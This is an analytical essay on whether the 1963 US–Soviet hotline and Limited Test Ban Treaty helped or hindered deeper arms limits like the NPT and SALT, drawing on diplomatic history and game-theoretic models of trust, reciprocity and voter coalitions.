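# Are Partial Arms Control Agreements Stepping Stones or Safety Valves?

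## The 1963 hotline and test ban, and two readings of them

Arms control is the attempt by rival states to limit, by agreement, the weapons they build, test or deploy. Many agreements are partial. They restrict some activities or open a line of communication, but leave the main competition free to continue. Deeper limits, such as a cut in the number of weapons or a ban on all nuclear tests, restrict the competition itself. People who want deeper limits have long disagreed about whether to welcome partial ones. A small agreement might show two rivals that they can negotiate successfully and so lead to a larger one, or it might calm a worried public and leave governments freer to go on competing.

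The standard case is a pair of agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached within seven weeks in the summer of 1963. One set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline". The other, made together with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, followed in 1968 and obliges its parties to negotiate on disarmament. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first US–Soviet limits on missiles and missile defences. Did the 1963 agreements help to bring these about, delay something better, or make no difference? The question matters again now that governments are making their first, mostly partial, agreements on artificial intelligence.

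### Fallout and the missile crisis

Two fears motivated the agreements. The older was the fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that an open-air nuclear explosion spreads downwind. In March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific that was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected. The debris sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the people of a nearby atoll, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. In 1959, the JFK Library notes, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States. Still, a Gallup poll in July 1961 found that Americans approved of testing by two to one.

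The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also raised fears of a nuclear war that neither side intended. The popular account *Hotline established between Washington and Moscow* describes how slow relays delayed messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev.

Both remedies had been proposed before the crisis. Washington suggested rapid communications between heads of government in April 1962 and Moscow did so in July, but each proposal was part of a sweeping plan for general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its plan. In December, two months after the crisis, the United States suggested taking up such measures one at a time, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The test ban followed a similar course. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how Kennedy and the British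 prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in September 1961, and how Moscow held out for a ban on all tests. Khrushchev dropped that condition on 2 July 1963, three weeks after a conciliatory speech by Kennedy at American University in Washington. The proposals had changed rather little since before the crisis, but the governments had become willing to accept one part without the rest.

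### The terms of the two agreements

American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day. The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), mainly requires each government to keep its own end of the link working continuously and to deliver promptly to its leader any message from the other leader. It does not require either government to send or answer a message in a crisis, and it does not define the "emergency" for which the link exists. The Americans had argued beforehand that listing the situations that would qualify was neither necessary nor desirable.

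The hotline carried only text. A telegraph circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. Each side gave the other four sets of teleprinters, prepared the coding tapes that the other needed to read its messages, and delivered the tapes through the other's embassy. This cooperation was modest, but it was routine and had to continue for years. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that "more encompassing measures" would follow.

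Talks on the test ban opened in Moscow on 15 July, with Averell Harriman leading for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain. Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection on Soviet soil, and Washington did not trust distant instruments to distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. This ended hopes of a full test ban, which would also have covered underground explosions. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, told Kimball and Boese that the Americans had tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew, the experts on underground tests, but nobody answered. The negotiators turned to the narrower ban and had a text in ten days. The three countries' foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

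The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also bans explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal, because an outside observer could hardly tell one from a weapons test. Underground explosions remain legal as long as no radioactive debris crosses the border of the state that conducts them. The treaty provides for no inspectors or international body, and each party monitors the others with its own instruments.

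The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a history with declassified American documents, shows that the White House needed this exit to win over the Senate. Washington had Chinese tests in mind as a possible reason to leave, while Moscow was thinking of French tests. Any amendment requires the consent of all three original parties, so each of them can veto an extension of the ban to underground tests.

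The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, after almost three weeks of floor debate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had already secured a promise of vigorous underground testing. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, but France and China did not join. President Charles de Gaulle refused to sign even though Kennedy offered to explore alternatives that would make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, and France continued those tests until 1974. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

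The main dates, from the crisis to the first SALT agreements, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 12 December 1962 | The United States proposes a communications link as a measure that could stand alone |
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy announces test ban talks in his American University speech |
| 20 June 1963 | American and Soviet diplomats sign the hotline memorandum |
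| 2 July 1963 | Khrushchev accepts a ban that leaves out underground tests |
| 15–25 July 1963 | Negotiators in Moscow agree on the treaty text |
| 5 August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the test ban |
| 30 August 1963 | The hotline goes into service |
| 24 September 1963 | The US Senate approves the test ban |
| 10 October 1963 | The test ban enters into force |
| 16 October 1964 | China explodes its first nuclear device |
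| 1967 | Washington uses the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war |
| 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| 1969 | SALT begins |
| 30 September 1971 | The superpowers agree to modernize the hotline |
| 1972 | SALT produces the first limits on missiles and missile defences |

Larger arms talks can also improve an earlier, smaller agreement, as happened with the hotline in 1971. A working group drawn from the SALT delegations negotiated the new hotline agreement, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984).

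### The stepping-stone reading

On the stepping-stone reading, a partial agreement makes deeper limits more likely or brings them sooner. Kennedy, its original advocate, spoke on television on 26 July, the day after the delegations initialled the treaty. In *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) conceded that the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, halt weapons production or restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, but he claimed four benefits: lower tension and wider agreement, less fallout, a brake on the spread of nuclear weapons, and a limit on the arms race that left the United States safer than unrestricted testing would. He called the treaty "an important first step" and ended with the Chinese proverb about the journey of a thousand miles.

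Kennedy also described in the speech how one step might lead to another. The two sides could "gain confidence and experience in peaceful collaboration", and they could extend the ban to more countries and later to other forms of testing. He named possible next agreements, including controls on the numbers and types of armaments and further limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, which became the subjects of SALT and the NPT. The forecast was respectable, but those agreements could have come about for reasons unrelated to the test ban, and Kennedy himself said that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow.

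All three governments expressed the hope that the test ban would lead to further agreements. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), which contains the communiqué and treaty text, describes the ban as an "important first step". In the treaty's preamble, the parties seek to end all nuclear test explosions "for all time" and say they are determined to continue negotiating. Article I adds that the ban on underground explosions that spread debris abroad does not prejudice a later treaty banning all underground explosions. Neither passage sets a date for that later treaty or obliges anyone to conclude it. Some governments without nuclear weapons also described the agreements as first steps. In the United Nations' *Question of general and complete disarmament*, Nigeria's delegate counts the hotline, the test ban and a pledge to keep weapons of mass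 destruction out of space as first tentative steps towards disarmament.

The idea also appears in papers that the administration did not expect the public to read, which suggests it was more than a way for Kennedy to win a Senate vote. In February 1963 analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that a test ban would do much by itself to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. Burr and Montford report that they favoured one partly because they thought it would give other measures against proliferation a significantly better chance. The analysts wrote when a full ban was still the goal, so their judgement applies only partly to the treaty that emerged. They also wrongly expected a ban to help bring French and Chinese testing to an early halt.

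### The safety-valve reading

The safety-valve reading is that a partial agreement relieves the pressure for deeper limits and so delays them or makes them less likely. The journalist I. F. Stone made an early and forceful case for it in "The Test Ban Comedy", an essay published in The New York Review of Books in May 1970. Stone argued that the campaign against testing had succeeded because it gave people a more immediate worry than the end of the world, which was that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was in their babies' milk. Once the tests moved underground, the milk was safe, the campaign could point only to the general danger of the arms race, and support "evaporated rapidly". In Stone's view, SALT could and should have begun in 1963, roughly six years before it did.

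Stone's essay gives two explanations for why deeper limits did not follow, and they are hard to reconcile. One is that the treaty used up the public's anger. The other is that Kennedy had never wanted wider talks and deliberately kept the agreement narrow, while Khrushchev was ready to discuss inspection posts against surprise attack and a freeze in military budgets. If the second is right, Kennedy's preferences would have prevented deeper limits with or without a treaty. The safety-valve reading holds only if public anger was strong enough to move a reluctant government, and Stone doubted that public opinion alone could have produced even the limited ban.

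The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, attacked the step-by-step argument within a month of the signing. In the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963), Zhou calls it duplicitous and points to three underground tests that the United States had carried out since 5 August. His complaint was more about governments than the public: states that had once opposed underground tests and growing stockpiles could no longer object, because they had signed a treaty that made both legitimate. China was preparing its own test and had strong reasons to discredit the treaty, but Zhou was right that the signatories meant to keep testing underground. He also identified a way that a treaty could weaken pressure for further limits even if voters' views did not change.

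The main scholarly statement of the safety-valve reading is the historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), which traced American attitudes to nuclear weapons from 1963 to 1980, a period in which protest declined. Boyer argued that the test ban treaty and the talks that followed gave millions of Americans the sense that the issue was "under control" (quoted by Studio C Chicago), but he added that Vietnam and Watergate had also drawn the public's attention.

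Some writers hold both readings at once. Kimball and Boese, in their anniversary essay for the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such treaties, write that the ban "unexpectedly tempered public pressure" and government action towards a full test ban and other agreements. They later describe it as a precedent for disarmament treaties and an example of bitter adversaries pursuing common interests. They cite no polls or diplomatic papers for either claim. The two readings are compatible, because a treaty can make negotiators more confident and voters less insistent in the same year. It then matters which effect was larger, and for which stricter limit. The test ban might have eased the way to the NPT while removing the best argument for a full test ban.

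### The no-effect reading

Perhaps the agreements of 1963 changed little in either direction. On this no-effect reading, a common cause, such as a crisis or a thaw in relations, produced both the early agreements and the later ones. Stone quotes a version of this argument by Roger Hilsman, a former official in the Kennedy administration. The Soviet leaders faced a strategic imbalance, a quarrel with China and more demands on their budget than they could meet. Hilsman thought these problems led them first to put missiles into Cuba and then, when that failed, to accept a test ban.

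Hilsman was explaining the thaw of 1963, so extending his argument to the NPT of 1968 or the SALT agreements of 1972 requires further evidence. The documents provide some for the NPT. In August 1962, before the missile crisis and a year before the test ban, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that both countries would be better off if no more states acquired nuclear weapons. Moscow worried about a West German bomb and Washington about a Chinese one. This shared interest was strong and predated the test ban, so it might have led to a non-proliferation treaty without it. The argument is harder to extend to SALT, because Khrushchev fell from power in 1964 and different leaders on both sides conducted those talks.

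### What each reading predicts

The readings differ on what would have happened if governments had not made the partial agreements. The 1963 treaty looks like a poor substitute for a full test ban, but the Moscow talks give little reason to think that a full ban was available that July. The more realistic alternative is no treaty, with more tests in the open air, more fallout and continued public anger. Anyone defending the safety-valve reading then has to show that this anger would have forced something larger within a few years, and that the result would have been worth the extra fallout. Those who see the agreements as stepping stones need evidence that the NPT and SALT negotiators would have started later, or achieved less, without them.

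The existence of those later treaties settles nothing, because all three readings allow for it. They part company over the details:

| Reading | Later treaties | Weapons programmes | Public pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone | Come sooner or go further than they otherwise would; negotiators draw on the wording, contacts and trust of 1963 | Restraint spreads from testing to the weapons themselves, perhaps after a delay | Holds up, or moves on to the next goal |
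| Safety-valve | Come later or stay shallow, with the full test ban the chief casualty | Continue or speed up wherever the treaty allows, above all underground | Falls soon after the signing, and most among people whose main worry was fallout |
| No-effect | Follow crises, budgets and shared interests, on much the same schedule as without 1963 | Follow technology and rivalry; tests change location and little else | Rises and falls with war scares and with competing issues such as Vietnam |

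Timing can help distinguish the two readings. If antinuclear protest was already shrinking before August 1963, or held up until protesters turned to the Vietnam War, the treaty is an unlikely cause of its decline. A sharp drop in the months after the signing, before large numbers of American troops went to Vietnam in 1965, would be much harder to explain without the treaty. Good evidence that the treaty helped lead to later agreements would be negotiators in 1968 or 1972 reusing the language of 1963, or arguing in private that Soviet conduct under the test ban had made a larger agreement safe to sign.

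## Theory: when a small agreement helps or blocks a larger one

Any effect the 1963 agreements had on the chances of SALT came through what they changed in the years between, such as how far one government trusted the other or how many voters still wanted further limits. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have described several ways this can happen. Those that help a larger agreement mostly work between governments, while those that block it mostly work inside each country, so the same treaty can set off both.

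### Learning whether a rival is reliable

A government considering a deep agreement rarely knows whether its rival would keep it. A small agreement is a low-risk way to find out, much as a retailer might place a small order with an unfamiliar factory before placing a large one.

The economist Joel Watson formalized this idea in *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), which models two long-term partners who are each unsure of the other. Together they set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient outcomes, the partners generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. Good and bad partners reveal themselves quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. This last result matters for arms control because rivals usually begin by expecting the worst.

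Suppose, for illustration, that a government gains 10 from a full arms agreement if its rival complies and loses 40 if the rival cheats, and that half of all rivals are reliable. The expected value of signing is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so a sensible government refuses. It would sign only if it were more than 80% sure that its rival would comply.

Now suppose that the two sides can first try an agreement one-tenth the size, worth 1 if the rival keeps it and −4 if the rival cheats. The full agreement follows only if the rival keeps the smaller one. A reliable rival keeps both, for a total of 11. An unreliable one cheats during the trial, for a total of −4. The expected value is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. The trial helps because the government can find out whether its rival is reliable while risking only a tenth as much, even though the rival is no more trustworthy than before.

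This works only if unreliable rivals give themselves away. A shrewd one would behave well during the trial and wait for the bigger prize. If 20% of unreliable rivals do that, the whole gain disappears:

| Type of rival | Chance | Trial | Full agreement | Total | Chance × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 50% | +1 | +10 | +11 | +5.5 |
| Unreliable, cheats during the trial | 40% | −4 | None | −4 | −1.6 |
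| Unreliable, waits and cheats later | 10% | +1 | −40 | −39 | −3.9 |
| All rivals | 100% | | | | 0 |

Being more careful after the trial would not make the plan worthwhile. Of every 60 rivals that comply during the trial, 50 are reliable, so the government is 83% confident and goes ahead with the full agreement. But signing with the other 10 does enough harm to cancel what it gained. Once more than a quarter of unreliable rivals are willing to wait until after the trial to cheat, good behaviour in the trial no longer justifies the full agreement.

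A small trial therefore does less harm if it fails, but it also gives a dishonest rival less reason to cheat early. If cheating would gain nothing, even a dishonest rival complies, and the other side learns nothing about whether to trust it. The hotline came close to this, because a Soviet government planning to break a future missile treaty would still have been willing to keep its teleprinters running. The test ban demanded more, because atmospheric tests had military uses. But such tests are hard to hide, so years of Soviet compliance showed mainly that Moscow did not break rules when others could easily catch it.

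Governments can also renegotiate an agreement while it is under way. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, finds that starting small remains viable even under a demanding form of renegotiation, but the partners take longer to reveal whether they can be trusted. Real arms control probably resembles this slower process.

The trial also helps only if the government is willing to act on violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the negotiating process. A government that behaves this way signs the full agreement even after the rival has cheated on the trial. It then loses 44 in total if the rival is unreliable, and the expected value of starting with a trial drops to −16.5. This is slightly worse than signing the full agreement at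 once, so a government that expects to overlook violations would do better to skip the trial.

### Reciprocated gestures

In Watson's models, a small agreement reveals what a rival was already like. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought small steps could also change how a rival behaved. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he proposed a strategy called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, which resembles an arms race in reverse. One side makes a small conciliatory move without waiting for a treaty, the other responds with its own, and the moves get larger.

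Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, lists ten fairly strict rules for these steps. A government must never give up its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack or to meet a conventional one. It should announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, invite a response, and carry out the step on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be bigger; if not, the government continues with steps of about the same size, spread across different subjects and regions. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step has to be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

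Osgood wanted a state to invite its rival to respond and warned against demanding it, because he believed that a voluntary reply did most to soften the rival's attitude. The article *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) is stricter and counts a step as genuine only if no demand for a reply comes before or after it.

GRIT and the logic of a trial conflict on how to treat a rival that does not respond. In the trial, a betrayal ends the relationship, whereas Osgood would persist for a considerable time because he expected pressure to reciprocate to build up. As a safeguard, the steps stop growing, but repeated losses still add up. With the numbers used above, ten betrayed trials do as much damage as one betrayed full agreement.

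The summer of 1963 became the standard example. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed it in a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment", and Osgood later adopted the phrase. In Osgood's account, Kennedy opened on 10 June by announcing that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere unless another country resumed. On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed this and said he had ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. The website Russia Matters lists further moves in the months after the test ban, including cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear explosive material, and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. The two sides announced these without negotiating them in detail. Osgood judged the experiment a success because each side answered most of the other's moves with comparable ones.

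The hotline is usually included in this sequence because it came ten days after Kennedy's speech, but both governments had proposed a link in 1962, so it can hardly count as a reply to the speech. It is also unclear whether anyone was conducting an experiment. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But according to a 1987 article in the Portland magazine Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled not hearing of GRIT until long afterwards and said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy may have read the book and never mentioned it to Bundy. Even so, a few improvised gestures during a thaw are a poor test of a strategy that relies on announcing a deliberate policy and sticking to it.

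In passages that the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, Etzioni explains why the gestures stopped. Officials thought the public mood was "getting out of hand", with people in the West hoping for too many further agreements. West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. Moscow had also begun to offer its own initiatives, so Washington had to keep responding or spoil the new atmosphere.

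If Etzioni was right, the public in the autumn of 1963 wanted more agreements, and the government slowed down partly for that reason. This does not fit well with a simple safety-valve reading, in which the treaty satisfied people almost at once. But the stepping-stone reading also needs some revision, because gestures apparently continue only as long as leaders want to make them or somebody forces them to. The magazine article concludes that only a sustained and broad public lobby could keep such a process going, and a partial agreement may reduce that public pressure.

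Osgood described SALT I and SALT II as agreements "to increase nuclear capabilities on both sides", so he would not have accepted them as proof that small steps lead to large ones.

### Practice with verification, and people who stay on

A deeper agreement usually needs more checking, and a shallow one might give both sides practice at it. Osgood hoped it would, and he recommended early steps that outsiders could easily confirm, expecting them to reduce suspicion and resistance to verification.

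How much practice a government gets at verification depends on what it has to check. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, notes that some arms agreements make no provision for verification, either because the parties trust one another or because violations would be too obvious or too unimportant to require it. The test ban relied on violations being obvious. SALT needed verification because the parties did not trust each other and had to count missiles inside a closed country, a task for which monitoring the air for debris was poor preparation.

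The wording of the treaties is also good evidence that negotiators build on earlier work. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, traces the phrase "national technical means of verification", which refers to satellites and other instruments that a country operates for itself, to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Diplomats used it again in the SALT I agreement on missiles, in SALT II and in two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. In this case, though, the earliest work they built on was part of SALT itself.

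Better technology may explain the growth of arms control more than practice with smaller agreements does. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argues that reconnaissance satellites played a key role because they let each side see more and reduced the need for costly and controversial inspections. The superpowers would have had strong military reasons to build these satellites even without a ban on atmospheric tests.

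People can also carry expertise and contacts from one agreement to the next. *The emergence of cooperation* attributes a key role in nuclear arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share technical ideas about a problem. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders relied heavily on the experts' theories and models. A signed agreement could give such experts status, regular work and counterparts abroad, and could keep an office open after its political sponsors had left. A Hoover Institution essay uses the test ban negotiations of 1961 to 1963 to show how much a small federal agency can contribute.

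Those dates are a problem for the stepping-stone reading, because the experts and the agency were at work before the test ban. They helped produce it and might have gone on to SALT without it. The treaty led to later agreements through these people only if it gave them access or influence they would otherwise have lacked. The exchange of coding tapes for the hotline kept some contact going, but it is doubtful that anyone who mattered in SALT learned anything from it.

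### Reassurance and the removal of visible harm

The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the best-known account of how a government can calm people without giving them much. *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) argues that large, unorganized groups often settle for signs of protection, such as a new law or a regulator, while small, well-organized groups obtain the tangible benefits. Most people do not follow what happens afterward. On this account, the signing of an arms control treaty reassures the public while the weapons laboratories continue their work. Stone made much the same complaint in *The New York Review of Books*, describing disarmament negotiations as a "theater of delusion" and the test ban as the outstanding example.

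Symbolic reassurance depends on a false belief, so accurate information should weaken it. Kennedy was frank in his television speech about what the treaty left out, and anyone who took this in had little reason to think the arms race was over. But many people may have remembered the ceremony and forgotten the caveats. Experiments on modest and strong measures can test this possibility.

Sometimes people are calmer because the danger has actually fallen, as in Stone's point about strontium in milk. Parents who stopped worrying after the test ban were right to, and more information would not have made them worry again, but the pressure for deeper limits could still fall.

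Even Osgood offers a psychological reason to expect this. He argued that people respond more to immediate, concrete consequences than to remote, symbolic ones, and he gave the possibility of nuclear war as an example of the remote kind. Contaminated milk was an example of the concrete kind. In 1983 Osgood concluded that one of the most useful things that could happen would be a major nuclear accident, preferably a military one, with full television coverage, because it might save millions of lives by forcing people to act. A treaty that removes a visible harm would instead reduce attention to the nuclear danger, even if everyone understands its terms.

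The two mechanisms should produce different evidence. If a treaty has falsely reassured people, they will overestimate what it does. If it has only removed an urgent grievance, they may describe the treaty accurately and still tell pollsters they favour a full test ban, but they will stop marching for one. Support for a full ban could therefore hold steady in polls while membership of protest groups collapses.

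### Payments to opponents and the loss of allies

A partial agreement has opponents too, and a government may have to offer them something to let it pass. In 1963 the American government promised its armed services vigorous underground testing. Such concessions can outlast the vote and strengthen opposition to a larger agreement, because money for laboratories and test sites supports scientists, contractors and members of Congress who then have a reason to resist it.

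The promise does this harm only if it changes what happens. If the tests would have gone ahead anyway, the government gave its opponents nothing new. A temporary concession, or one that helped a laboratory move into other work, could even make later limits easier.

Deeper limits can also lose supporters who wanted only part of them. In *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, the economist Philip Levy (1997) works out this logic for trade, using countries that can sign a deal with one partner before voting on free trade with many. If the first deal brings especially large gains to the people whose votes decide the matter, they will block the broader agreement because it would leave them worse off. Suppose the deciding voter would gain 6 from the full agreement and 8 from the partial one. This voter would accept the full agreement if it were offered first, but would reject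 it after accepting the partial one, because switching would mean giving up 2.

Levy also concludes that a two-country deal can never increase political support for free trade among many countries. The deciding voter approves a partial deal only if it is an improvement, and the full agreement must then be better than that deal, not just better than having no agreement. A voter who would lose 2 from the full agreement still opposes it after gaining 3 from a partial one. In *A political-economic analysis of free-trade agreements*, a comment on Levy's article, Liu identifies a problem in the model's production function, the formula relating capital and labour to output, and reworks the model with a different one. The argument about the deciding voter does not depend on the choice of formula.

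Levy's conclusion that a partial deal cannot help depends on voters knowing from the start what each agreement is worth to them, with nothing to learn about their trading partners. If a partial deal shows that a distrusted rival keeps its promises, the full agreement looks safer than before and some opponents may change their minds. Partners do learn a great deal in Watson's model, but it has no voters, so no coalition can break up. Governments in an arms race are uncertain about their rivals and also need support at home, so neither model alone is enough to predict the outcome.

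In a hypothetical vote, 35 of 100 voters want deep limits on nuclear weapons, 25 want only an end to fallout, and 40 oppose any limits. At first the 25 support deep limits because nothing else on offer would end fallout, so deep limits have 60 votes. Then the government signs a partial deal that ends fallout. If this satisfies all 25 and they turn against anything further, deep limits have only 35 votes, 16 short of a majority. To restore the majority, the partial deal would have to win over at least 16 of the 40 opponents, perhaps by showing them that the rival can be trusted. One treaty is unlikely to persuade that many, since it would mean changing the minds of two in five opponents.

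The answer depends on what the satisfied voters do. If only 9 of the 25 stop supporting deep limits, the limits still have 51 votes without any converts. If all 25 stay at home instead of voting no, 3 converts are enough to win 38 to 37. The safety-valve reading is most convincing if fallout was the only concern of a large group and these people actively resisted going further. Loss of interest alone does less damage in a vote, although it may do more to a protest movement, which depends on people turning up.

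The voting rule matters as well. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. If the 100 voters were senators, deep limits would be 7 votes short before the partial deal and 32 short after it. The partial deal would have reduced support for deep limits, but it would not have blocked a treaty that was within reach.

Supporters of deep limits could try to avoid the problem by joining the 40 opponents to vote down the partial deal. But they would be betting that the other 25 would stay angry, and it is understandable that campaigners didn't take that risk in 1963.

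### Why compliance proves little

If both sides keep a partial agreement for years, that is only weak evidence that they could keep a larger one, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering the "managerial school", scholars who had found that states generally comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. These scholars blamed most violations on vague wording, limited resources or events beyond a government's control. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it would stay high if treaties demanded more.

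"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" uses the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts in music funding have done any harm. She counts mistakes at concerts, finds that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals make hardly any more than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to violate. Their compliance may only show that they chose treaties that were easy to comply with.

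The important feature of an agreement is its depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show how depth affects enforcement, they use the example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both would gain from joint cuts, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its own tariffs again for a time. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is general to this kind of game. A promise to do slightly less of something can survive with almost no enforcement,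 so its survival is little evidence that a bigger promise would hold.

By this standard SALT was not very deep. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. It also allowed more submarine missiles and did little to restrict improvements in quality. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues regard both agreements as shallow. If the test ban did lead to SALT, one undemanding agreement may have led to another, though SALT at least covered the right weapons.

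The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, cut the warheads it covered by 40% without strong enforcement. They concede that such agreements exist, but point out that the Soviet political system was collapsing, which makes it almost impossible to know how many weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaty. Such a large change in a rival's politics could produce deep cuts regardless of earlier treaties.

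Downs later looked for the same pattern in 50 environmental agreements. Agreements that brought about more change also tended to have stronger enforcement provisions, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. The measure of depth was crude, since it credited a treaty with all the change in behaviour since its signing. Downs also compared two ways of starting small. Fourteen of the agreements began with many members and soft commitments, and nearly a third of these appeared to have achieved nothing. The seven that began with fewer members and much stricter enforcement produced significantly more cooperation, and their membership grew by an average of 308%.

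This suggests that a few committed countries may do better to begin with a demanding agreement and recruit others than to begin with a weak one and hope to strengthen it. But Downs warns that this may not work in security, where leaving out an unwilling state can defeat the purpose. In 1963 no useful limit on the superpower arms race could begin without the Soviet Union, so the only way to start small was to ask for less.

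Downs adds a reason to be wary of inferring cause from the order of events. Agreements that nobody gains by breaking, such as procedures for emergencies at sea, are the easiest to reach when mistrust is at its worst, so they tend to come early. Deeper agreements come later, if at all, because they need conditions that take longer to develop. One would therefore expect a hotline, then a test ban, then missile limits, even if none of them had helped the next.

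### When each mechanism should dominate

Whether a partial agreement helps or blocks a larger one depends largely on what is preventing deeper limits. If the public and the legislature would accept deeper limits but neither government trusts the other, both governments can learn a lot from a partial agreement, with little risk of losing support for further limits. But if a government prefers to keep its weapons, only outside pressure will change its position, and a deal that relieves that pressure does harm. Both obstacles were present in 1963, when inspections were in dispute and the American armed services wanted to continue testing.

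Timing also matters, because voters can lose interest within months, while a government may need years to judge whether a rival keeps its word. A partial agreement is therefore most dangerous when deeper limits are nearly within reach and depend on a coalition that may not last. If deeper limits are a decade away anyway, trust has more time to develop and there is less of an immediate opportunity to waste.

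Each mechanism also has conditions of its own:

| Mechanism | Should matter most when |
|---|---|
| Learning about a rival | The rival could gain by cheating on the small agreement, the other side would notice, and a violation would stop the larger one |
| Reciprocated gestures | Mutual fear drives the rivalry more than conflicting aims do, and leaders can respond without waiting for a treaty |
| Practice with verification | The larger agreement needs the same methods of checking |
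| Lasting officials and institutions | The small agreement creates posts and contacts that would not otherwise exist, and they survive a change of leaders |
| Symbolic reassurance | The agreement looks more ambitious than it is and few people follow the details |
| Removal of visible harm | Governments can end the harm that people notice without reducing the main danger |
| Payments to opponents | Opponents can block the small agreement, and what they receive strengthens them for years |
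| Loss of allies | Deeper limits have a narrow majority, and many of its members wanted only what the small agreement provides |

Under some conditions, none of these mechanisms should matter much. The strategist Colin Gray used to mock the arms control of the 1920s to the 1990s with the line "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", which the National Institute for Public Policy quotes with approval. Gray thought that agreements follow good relations and fail between hostile states, which is a general version of the no-effect reading. The most useful tests of this view are cases in which relations got worse after the small agreement but the rivals still negotiated a larger one.

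## The diplomatic record: from 1963 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT

The NPT is a good test of Gray's view that arms agreements follow good relations. President Lyndon Johnson began bombing North Vietnam in March 1965. Relations with Moscow worsened that year and were close to a freeze for much of the next two, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. American and Soviet diplomats still agreed on the core of the NPT in December 1966, so a general thaw cannot explain it. The remaining explanations are the experience of 1963 and both governments' interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. The Office of the Historian credits converging interests for the agreements of those years.

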